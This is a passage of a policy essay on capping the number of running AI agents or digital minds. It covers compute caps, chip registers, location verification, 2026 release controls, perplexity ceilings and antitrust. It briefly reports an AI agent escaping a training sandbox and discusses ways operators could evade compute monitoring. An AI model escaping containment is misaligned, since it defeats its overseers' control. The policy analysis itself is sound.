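Under AULA, lawyers would do much of the work of supervising an agent before it acted, by drafting the contracts that software would then apply to each act. Blycha and colleagues warn that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents, so a small company could not safely skimp on it. They expect lawyers to learn new skills to "capture this new market".

They do not estimate the cost of compliance. A fixed cost per operator would burden small entrants most, as with compulsory tests for new models, but a fee per copy would not. The table adds each kind of charge to the cost example, using invented yearly amounts.

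| | Incumbent's average cost | Entrant's average cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registration | $10,100 | $20,000 | $9,900 |
| $5 million per operator | $10,105 | $20,500 | $10,395 |
| $50 per copy | $10,150 | $20,050 | $9,900 |

Registration widens the cost gap by $495, which is small compared with the $9,900 gap that training already causes. The increase would matter more in a trade where training was cheap or newcomers could start from an open-weight model. If training cost nothing, the two companies would have equal costs without registration, so the rule would create the incumbent's whole advantage.

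Experience could widen the gap. Under AULA, software would learn from the decisions of the human in charge, so it would refer fewer questions to that person over time. Suppose each copy refers ten questions a year, each costing $20 of a person's time, and that 100,000 recorded answers are enough to remove 90% of them. The incumbent's million copies would collect that many answers in less than four days, and it would pay about $22 per copy for the year. The entrant would need the whole year to collect them and would pay $200 per copy. A law could reduce this advantage by requiring large operators to share their records, with private details removed, though customers might object.

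Blycha and colleagues want to avoid heavy regulation. They would leave most terms to private contracts, and the government would only run or accredit the registers and refuse to deal with unregistered agents. But if banks and large customers also insisted on registration, a newcomer could hardly operate without registering. Nooriam, the company that developed the scheme's two communication protocols, now oversees them. The protocols are open to anyone, and Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over as more organisations adopt them. That would matter for competition, because whoever controls the standard can raise everyone's costs by changing it.

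Another proposal, by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, would burden small operators less. It has three levels of registration for agents. The lowest gives an agent only an identifier. The middle one records its purpose, its responsible operator, what data it may use and how independently it acts, in return for some legal protection. The highest adds a bond, which would again be cheapest for companies with good credit.

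A law could let operators with up to 10,000 copies use the lowest level and require the highest from everyone else. It would have to count all companies under the same control as one operator, or an incumbent with a million copies could split them among a hundred subsidiaries and qualify for the lowest level.

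## Computing power as the place to enforce a limit

Anyone who has a digital mind's files can copy them without an outsider noticing, but running the copies takes processors, electricity and buildings, which are much harder to hide. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, not counting the overheads of the data centres that house them. This is why Bostrom and Shulman wanted society to be able to inspect private hardware. Splitting a million agents among a hundred subsidiaries would not reduce the number of chips they need.

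The number of copies that a given stock of chips can run is:

instances = compute available ÷ (compute per instance at normal speed × speed)

One expert surveyed by Caviola and Saad assumed that a digital mind would need about as much computation as a human brain, which the expert put at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A trillion such minds running at normal speed would need 10¹² × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁷ FLOP/s.

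The world is a long way from having that much computing power. Researchers often measure AI compute in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Together these could perform 4 × 10²² operations a second, enough for 40 million minds if each needed 10¹⁵. At the higher estimate of 10¹⁹ for a human emulation, they could run only 4,000.

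A trillion minds would therefore need 25,000 times as much compute as existed at the end of 2025. If the world's stock kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, reaching that amount would take between ten and eleven years. The expert thought it might happen much sooner, because software also needs less compute each year to do the same work. If efficiency tripled every year, as the expert assumed, it would take about five years.

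### Counting copies or counting compute

A cap on the number of copies doesn't stop an early firm with spare chips from running its permitted copies faster. If ten firms may each run 100,000 copies, and one has enough chips to run its copies ten times as fast as the others, that firm can do more work than the other nine combined.

A cap on compute would remove this advantage. If each mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at normal speed and each firm may use 10²⁰, a firm can run 100,000 minds at normal speed or 10,000 at ten times that speed. In practice, very fast minds may need more compute than this calculation suggests, because chips spend more of their time waiting for data. A compute cap would also reward a newcomer with more efficient minds. If they needed half as much compute as the incumbent's, the newcomer could run twice as many.

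A compute cap is better suited to protecting jobs than elections. If every instance had a vote, an owner could gain votes by slowing its minds down to fit more of them on the same chips. At a thousandth of normal speed, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would run 100 million minds, each of which would experience less than a minute and a half per day. Elections therefore need a limit on the number of voters or a rule such as vote-sharing.

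A fixed compute cap also loosens as software improves. If the compute needed per instance halves every year, a cap that allows 1 million instances today will allow 8 million after three years. If efficiency triples every year, it will allow 27 million. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, although some of that comes from cheaper hardware.

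To hold the number of instances constant, the government would have to keep lowering the cap. It could define one permit as the compute needed to run a standard agent and remeasure it every year. But companies would argue over which agent was standard, and each would prefer a test on which its own agents appeared to need a lot of compute.

Operations per second are also an imperfect measure of how many agents a chip can run, because chips need enough memory to hold a model and fast connections to one another. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support nearly 80% more agent work than a year earlier, mainly because of better chips. Memory could limit emulations even more. One petabyte, the low end of the range given for a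 human emulation, would fill the memory of 12,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, although 5,000 could perform 10¹⁹ operations a second. A firm could exploit a cap on operations by buying chips with unusually large memories.

### How quickly experts expected numbers to grow

Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts to assume that the first conscious digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would then take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity is how much a being can benefit or suffer, so the forecasts don't directly estimate the number of digital minds.

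| Humans matched in welfare capacity | Median time after the first digital mind | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few experts expected growth to take centuries. Many respondents hedged their answers, and some called the question especially speculative.

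The medians imply thousandfold growth in the second year, then about tenfold a year for three years and fourfold a year for the next five. Chip production has not grown nearly fast enough to support a thousandfold increase in one year. But several of the experts' reasons for expecting rapid growth don't depend on new chips. For instance, the first developer might already own enough machines to run many copies, and could switch them from training to running the finished mind. A government that began to design its cap when the first thousand minds appeared might have only a year before there were a million.

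Some experts thought governments might slow the growth of the digital mind population with bans, limits on the rate of production or monitoring requirements. Monitoring might only become a serious constraint once the population was large, if larger populations cost more to monitor. Developers might also use digital minds only within the company at first. Another comment was that preventing a very large population would probably take stronger coordination than governments could achieve in time. These individual remarks don't show how likely the group as a whole considered any of these limits. Asked about halting the creation of digital minds until 2040, the experts disagreed, but slightly more of them leaned towards thinking it would be good.

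### A register of chips

The simplest tool would be a register listing every advanced chip, its owner and its location. Owners would report each sale, much as car owners do. It would need no new technology, but no such public register exists. Epoch AI has to estimate who owns the world's chips from company accounts, analysts' figures and news reports, and its *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of them under "Other".

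American proposals have focused on chips that go abroad. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) suggested that companies notify the government whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner. It thought the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could require this under its existing powers. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires some of this reporting, covering certain shipments to American companies in five countries.

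An export register would not cover most of the chips that matter for copying. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A copying limit would need a register of domestic chips, and no American law appears to require one.

### Checks on cloud customers

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a government could ask those companies to check who their customers are and how much computing power they use. This is technically easy, since cloud companies already measure usage for billing. In November 2026 the United States made such checks necessary for one group of customers, companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

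Exports of advanced chips to China have needed a licence since 2022, but Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries, as Epoch AI notes in its study of smuggling. BIS (2026) announced a new rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around the controls on shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

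The rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule measures compute. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which could run about 1,500 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

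Parts of the rule would be useful in a copying limit. It adds together data centres that share their work over a network, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by using several sites. It takes into account a customer's ultimate parent company as well as the subsidiary that signs the contract. It also covers chips whose use changes after the sale. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

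But the rule's purpose is almost the opposite of protecting latecomers. American controls are meant to limit the compute Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, and China has much less compute than the United States. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but makes an exception for qualifying companies with American headquarters. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import after the exporter files a report.

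American policy has not always been restrictive. According to Tang and Tran (2026) in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the government's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China helps Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute in the short term. The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of some model weights.

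None of these rules limits how much compute an American company may use at home or how many copies it may run. They are relevant mainly because officials have already written a legal definition of large-scale compute use that covers subsidiaries and linked sites.

### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks would help inspectors find out whether a registered chip is still where its owner says it is. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses the options with Jacob Feldgoise, who assessed them with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wanted a method that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and a method based on timing signals met all four requirements. Satellite positioning, video inspection and inventory software were among the methods that failed, because they were not secure enough.

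In the timing method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delays in the network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. To fake the chip's location, a smuggler would have to steal the secret key that identifies it and have another machine answer in its place.

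CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a supplement, since officials need to follow up when a chip seems to be in the wrong place.

The timing method appears to be almost ready for use. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that companies could add it cheaply through software alone. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration on H100s. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists several export checks that governments could introduce in about a year.

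The chip industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who is sponsoring a bill to require tracking, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

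*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a way to detect illegal diversion. The department could choose timed signals, inspections or another method. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones, which could allow an owner to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

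By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the bill, but it was considering it as one of three chip measures to include in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). China opposes the measures, and Chow (2026) reported its objections in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

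Knowing a chip's location would not be enough to enforce a copying limit. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. It also doubts that governments could track chips in real time on a large scale. A copying cap might not require continuous tracking, though. It might be enough to check occasionally that registered chips were still in a building open to inspection, where inspectors could ask who was using them.

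### Meters inside chips

A meter could record how many operations a chip performed, or stop the chip once the owner's permits ran out. Cloud companies already keep similar records for billing. Making a meter that the chip's owner can't alter is difficult, and such meters are the least developed of the proposed tools.

An unsigned policy memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, combines a register with a mechanism that would slow down any chip that failed its location checks. A similar mechanism could slow down chips whose owners had exceeded a compute limit. But whoever controlled the mechanism, or hacked it, could also shut down a competitor's business.

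The Chip Security Act avoids giving anyone this power. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require features that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. The government could still require meters under another law. Nvidia would presumably resist such a requirement, since its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware".

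A data centre can load one set of model weights and use it to serve many agents at once, processing their requests in batches. Even a perfect meter would therefore measure only how much work the chips had done, and counting the agents would require the operator's own records. Another practical advantage of limiting compute directly is that it doesn't require this count.

### Who has the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has the most, with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022.

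A rule that bound only five companies would cover more than two thirds of the compute, which makes enforcement easier. But the rule would give incumbents a role in policing their rivals. Google, for example, develops its own AI models and rents chips to Anthropic. If the law required Google to report how much compute each customer used, the company would have an official reason to collect information about a competitor.

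The compute of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the rate in 2023 at about sixfold, so growth has slowed. If the world's total compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, more than 60% of the compute that will exist a year from now doesn't exist yet. A government could therefore change who controls compute fairly quickly by limiting new purchases, without taking chips from anyone.

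No country appears to cap the share of compute that one company may own. A 25% cap would change little at first, because Google would already be at about the limit and none of the other four would be near it on average. If the world had 20 million H100 equivalents and Google owned 5 million, Google could own up to 13 million once the total reached 52 million. Buying a third of the new chips would bring it to 15.7 million, or 30%, so the cap would block the last 2.7 million. As with the spectrum cap of 1994, four companies could still own everything between them.

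An ownership cap would also miss some of the companies most likely to fill the market with digital workers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table compares these estimates with all the AI compute in the world and with the five developers' combined total.

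| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of all AI compute | Share of the five developers' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 9% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 8% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 6% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 5% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3% | 10% |

A 25% cap on each developer's share of the world's computing power would affect none of them. If the cap applied instead to each developer's share of their combined compute, OpenAI would have to give up about 211,000 H100 equivalents, or 12% of its compute, and Google DeepMind about 51,000. These amounts are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so officials would need better records before they could tell who had broken the rule.

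Google's AI laboratory uses only about a third of the compute Google owns. The rest goes to other products, such as search and advertising, and to cloud customers. If an ownership cap forced Google to buy fewer chips, it might keep the chips it needed for its own agents and rent fewer to competitors. A cap on use would avoid this, because compute that Google rented to Anthropic would count towards Anthropic's share.

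A cap on use could begin to matter fairly soon. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept doing so while the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, its share would rise from 9% at the end of 2025 to about 21% after two years and 32% after three. OpenAI may be unable to sustain that pace, since it would be competing for an ever larger share of the world's chips.

Shortages would make early access to chips more valuable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If this continues, a newcomer with a good model and willing customers may still be unable to outbid established companies for chips. A holdings cap would help by limiting how much those companies could buy, but a limit on total compute would make the shortage worse.

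### Small fleets and old chips

Hanson doubted that inspectors could find John Smith's 10,000 hidden copies. How hard they would be to find depends mostly on how much compute each copy needs. The New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon and Anthropic use, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. That comes to about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At those rates, with every chip running at full speed, Smith would need the following:

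| Type of copy | Operations per second for each copy | H100s for 10,000 copies | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent similar to GPT-5 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 80 | 130 kilowatts | $4 million |
| Emulation, low estimate | 10¹⁵ | 5,000 | 8 megawatts | $250 million |
| Emulation, high estimate | 10¹⁹ | 50 million | 79 gigawatts | $2.5 trillion |

(The figure for agents comes from dividing Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity for running models by its median estimate of 7 million digital workers.)

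Chips rarely run at full speed, so the number needed could be several times higher. Even then, Smith could hide 10,000 AI agents in an ordinary server room. If the high estimate is right, 10,000 emulations would need more chips than existed in the world at the end of 2025.

Someone trying to dominate a profession with a million agents might need more than 80,000 H100s and 130 megawatts if the agents ran at a tenth of full speed, and a power company would notice that much demand. A compute limit could therefore exempt small users and still catch anyone big enough to shut out competitors. The exemption would also spare newcomers most of the paperwork.

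Better software would gradually weaken this defence. If the compute needed per agent halved every year, the same million agents would need only about 16 megawatts after three years. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones soon, and anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind the leading ones. But customers will expect more by then, so a hidden fleet of three-year-old agents would threaten the rest of the market only if newer ones weren't much better at the work.

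Chips already in use are another weakness, because a new law might require meters or tracking only in new ones. Some could get location checks through a software update, as the H100 demonstration suggests, but owners who wanted to hide their chips could refuse to install it. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the chips sold by the end of 2025 will make up 38% of it after one year and only 6% after three. But if efficiency doubled every year, those chips could run eight times as many agents after three years, provided they still worked.

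### Hidden and foreign data centres

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips past export controls. Tavenner cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they could run about 900,000 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg, since investigators have good information only about the schemes they have uncovered. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources for finding the rest as extremely limited.

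Smuggled chips make up perhaps 2% of the world's total, so they would not undermine a limit meant to stop one company from dominating a large market. They could matter much more if the limit were meant to keep a dangerous mind from being copied at all.

A company could also run its copies legally in a country without a limit and sell their work over the internet. The American rule on remote access shows one possible response. A government could count a company's worldwide compute use towards its limit if the company sells to domestic customers. The government would need foreign data centres to help check the figures, but it could make access to its market depend on that help.

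The United States could enforce a limit on most of the world's compute by itself, and an agreement with China would bring the covered share to about 82%. China makes its own chips, which American rules on chip design would not cover, but these cannot yet replace American compute on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. But a strict American limit would help Chinese companies catch up and give customers elsewhere a reason to buy Chinese chips.

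### Telling copies from other work

A chip that runs a digital lawyer does much the same arithmetic as one that trains a new model or chooses advertisements. Google and Meta use large amounts of AI compute to recommend content and advertisements, and OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between research and serving customers. If the law limited only the running of digital minds, a company could describe a fleet of working agents as an experiment. Encryption could also stop a data centre's owner from seeing what its customers were running.

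One solution is to limit all large-scale AI compute, whatever it is for, so that officials would need to know only who was using the chips. But this would also restrict medical research and weather forecasting. A company that used its whole allowance to run digital workers would have none left to develop better ones. The limit might hurt a newcomer most, because it would still have to train its first model, while the incumbent would have finished its training before the limit applied.

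A more precise limit would exempt research but require companies to keep records that inspectors could compare with their sales. Research agents earn nothing from customers, so inspectors would have reason to question a company that sold a million agents' worth of legal work but reported only enough compute for 100,000. This would work less well for companies that used the agents themselves. An AI company could fill its research department with copies, and their work would generate no sales for inspectors to check against the records.

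### The power of whoever runs the register

A complete register would show which companies were expanding, where they kept their machines and perhaps when they were about to release a new product. Competitors and foreign spies would want this information. The agency that ran the register could also delay a newcomer by approving its chips slowly.

Leaving most of the information with the companies would reduce the risk. A register could hold only each chip's owner and approximate location, which can be checked with timed signals that don't reveal what the chip is doing. One agency could keep the register while a separate body set the limits, and a court could order approval if officials missed a deadline. To let outsiders see whether the cap was working, the agency could publish each large company's share of the total without giving the locations of its data centres.

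These safeguards would matter most for a cap on total compute, because officials would decide who got each additional permit. A holdings cap would require fewer decisions. If it applied only to companies with more than, say, 5% of the world's compute, officials would have fewer than 20 companies to watch, and a newcomer could buy its first chips without permission.

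## Release controls and company proposals in 2026

Since June 2026, an American developer may have needed government approval before selling access to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). By the end of the year, the leading developers were also proposing limits of their own. These limits don't restrict copying, but they raise the same questions as limits on copying would about who writes the rules and who checks them.

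### A voluntary test and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre noted that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the order could not have created one, because it invoked no existing law that would authorize such a requirement and the courts would soon have blocked it.

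The Commerce Department used its power over exports instead. On 12 June the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, according to Timothy B. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic would have struggled to check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

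OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quoted OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the two cases as proof that the order had created a compulsory approval system. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also called the result licensing in practice.

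The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about individual companies.

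Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the withdrawal as arbitrary, although Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer also raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, after almost a year of conflict that began over safeguards on military use of Claude. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether that suspicion is fair. A government that issued copying permits in the same way could deny them to a company it disliked without giving a reason.

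The withdrawal was possible because Anthropic controlled access to its models. Officials could not have recalled a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded. They also probably can't use export law to limit how many instances a company runs for American customers, so a copying cap would need a new law.

### What a month's wait costs a newcomer

The framework probably does not affect most small developers, because it covers only the most advanced models. It matters more to a newcomer that has just caught up with the leading developers.

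In the cost example, each copy earns $5,000 a year more than it costs to run. If officials hold a new model for the full 30 days, an entrant with 10,000 copies and no earlier model loses the whole month's margin, about $4.1 million, and may have to borrow to pay its staff while it waits. An incumbent with a million copies can keep selling its previous model. If the new model does 5% more work than the previous one, the incumbent loses about $59 million of its $411 million margin for the month, or a seventh.

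Published rules would reduce the damage, since a newcomer could prepare for the tests and tell its investors when to expect a decision. If the rules are secret, companies that have dealt with officials before have a better idea of what those officials want.

Staged release also creates early users. The organisations on the GPT-5.6 list could use as many of its agents as they could pay for, while their competitors had none. Officials were in effect deciding who could use the model, without limiting how many instances each organisation ran. A few weeks' lead may not matter much, but a year's would let the chosen firms win customers and train their agents on real work before others could start.

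### A ceiling on capability

The companies' proposals concern how capable models may become. OpenAI paused training and testing its best models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed test environment). On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

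Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

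Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. For each token in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The calculation is:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, equivalent to giving the correct token a 37% probability. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%.

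Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Companies that could not lower their loss would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

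A limit on loss would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this. But each company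 also tests on its own code, and a company that wanted to appear further from the limit could choose code that is harder to predict.

A ceiling on capability both helps and hurts a latecomer. It gives the latecomer time to catch up with the leaders, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* itself says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". But the latecomer's best way to overcome an incumbent's scale is to build a much better model, which the ceiling can prevent. An entrant whose copies must do twice the incumbent's work to compete, as in the cost example, has no chance if the incumbent is already at the ceiling.

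A ceiling might eventually help the entrant if it stayed in place for years, because matching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. It would help less if it rose every few months, since the leaders might already have their next models ready to release.

### What a limit on instances would have to measure

A company could obey a perplexity limit and still run a hundred million copies of its best permitted model. A limit on copying would need its own measure, and its effect would depend heavily on how workers were counted. If GPT-5 counted as 2.4 million workers, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for software tasks, OpenAI could quadruple its AI workforce under a cap of 10 million. If it counted as 80 million, the estimate based on human thought, OpenAI would have to stop running seven-eighths of that workforce.

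Measuring agents' work would be more reliable than counting them, because one running program can serve thousands of clients. Each company could report the tokens its models produce, adjusted for the useful work done per token. The report would have to cover copies that run on rented machines, that other firms run under licence, or that the company uses for its own research. It would still miss copies of published models.

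Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning closely resembles a problem with capping tokens. A cap on instances encourages companies to run each one faster, and a cap on tokens would similarly encourage them to get more work out of each token. That would be harmless if the cap is meant to protect electricity supplies, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap meant to protect jobs or latecomers.

### When competitors agree to do less

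A company that slows down alone does not usually break antitrust law, but it may fall behind its competitors. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. OpenAI said its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". If competitors agreed to slow down together, they would share that disadvantage, but antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back.

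On 18 September, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing models, violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They argue that progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

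The alleged agreement was public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for industry-wide coordination. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

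*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs present Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs' filing contains no internal documents. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, or object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

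The plaintiffs claim that subscribers are harmed by paying the same price for a worse product. If an agreement made a $20 monthly subscription 10% less valuable, a subscriber would lose $2 a month, and the law would triple the damages to $6. The loss will be hard to prove because nobody can observe how good the models would have been without the agreement. Levine (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs concede the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product. A court might also decide that public enthusiasm for an essay does not amount to an agreement.

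As of 3 October, the court hearing the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, had not allowed the four plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other subscribers (certified a class), and none of the companies had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

A pact to run fewer copies would be easier to challenge in court, because the court could measure the reduction in copies and the higher price. The four owners in the example of Shulman's copy groups might sincerely say they were protecting human jobs, but the pact would raise their combined profits from $6.4 billion to $10 billion a year.

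### Safety rules that competition law may allow

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies that jointly fixed the number of digital engineers for the same reason could expect a similar ruling.

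Shared safety standards have a better chance under antitrust law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a meeting of a fire safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled against them, but said that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgment and set through procedures that prevent interested members from biasing them. A common test for whether a model can escape its sandbox might qualify. A quota that incumbents wrote for themselves would look much more like the steel companies' vote.

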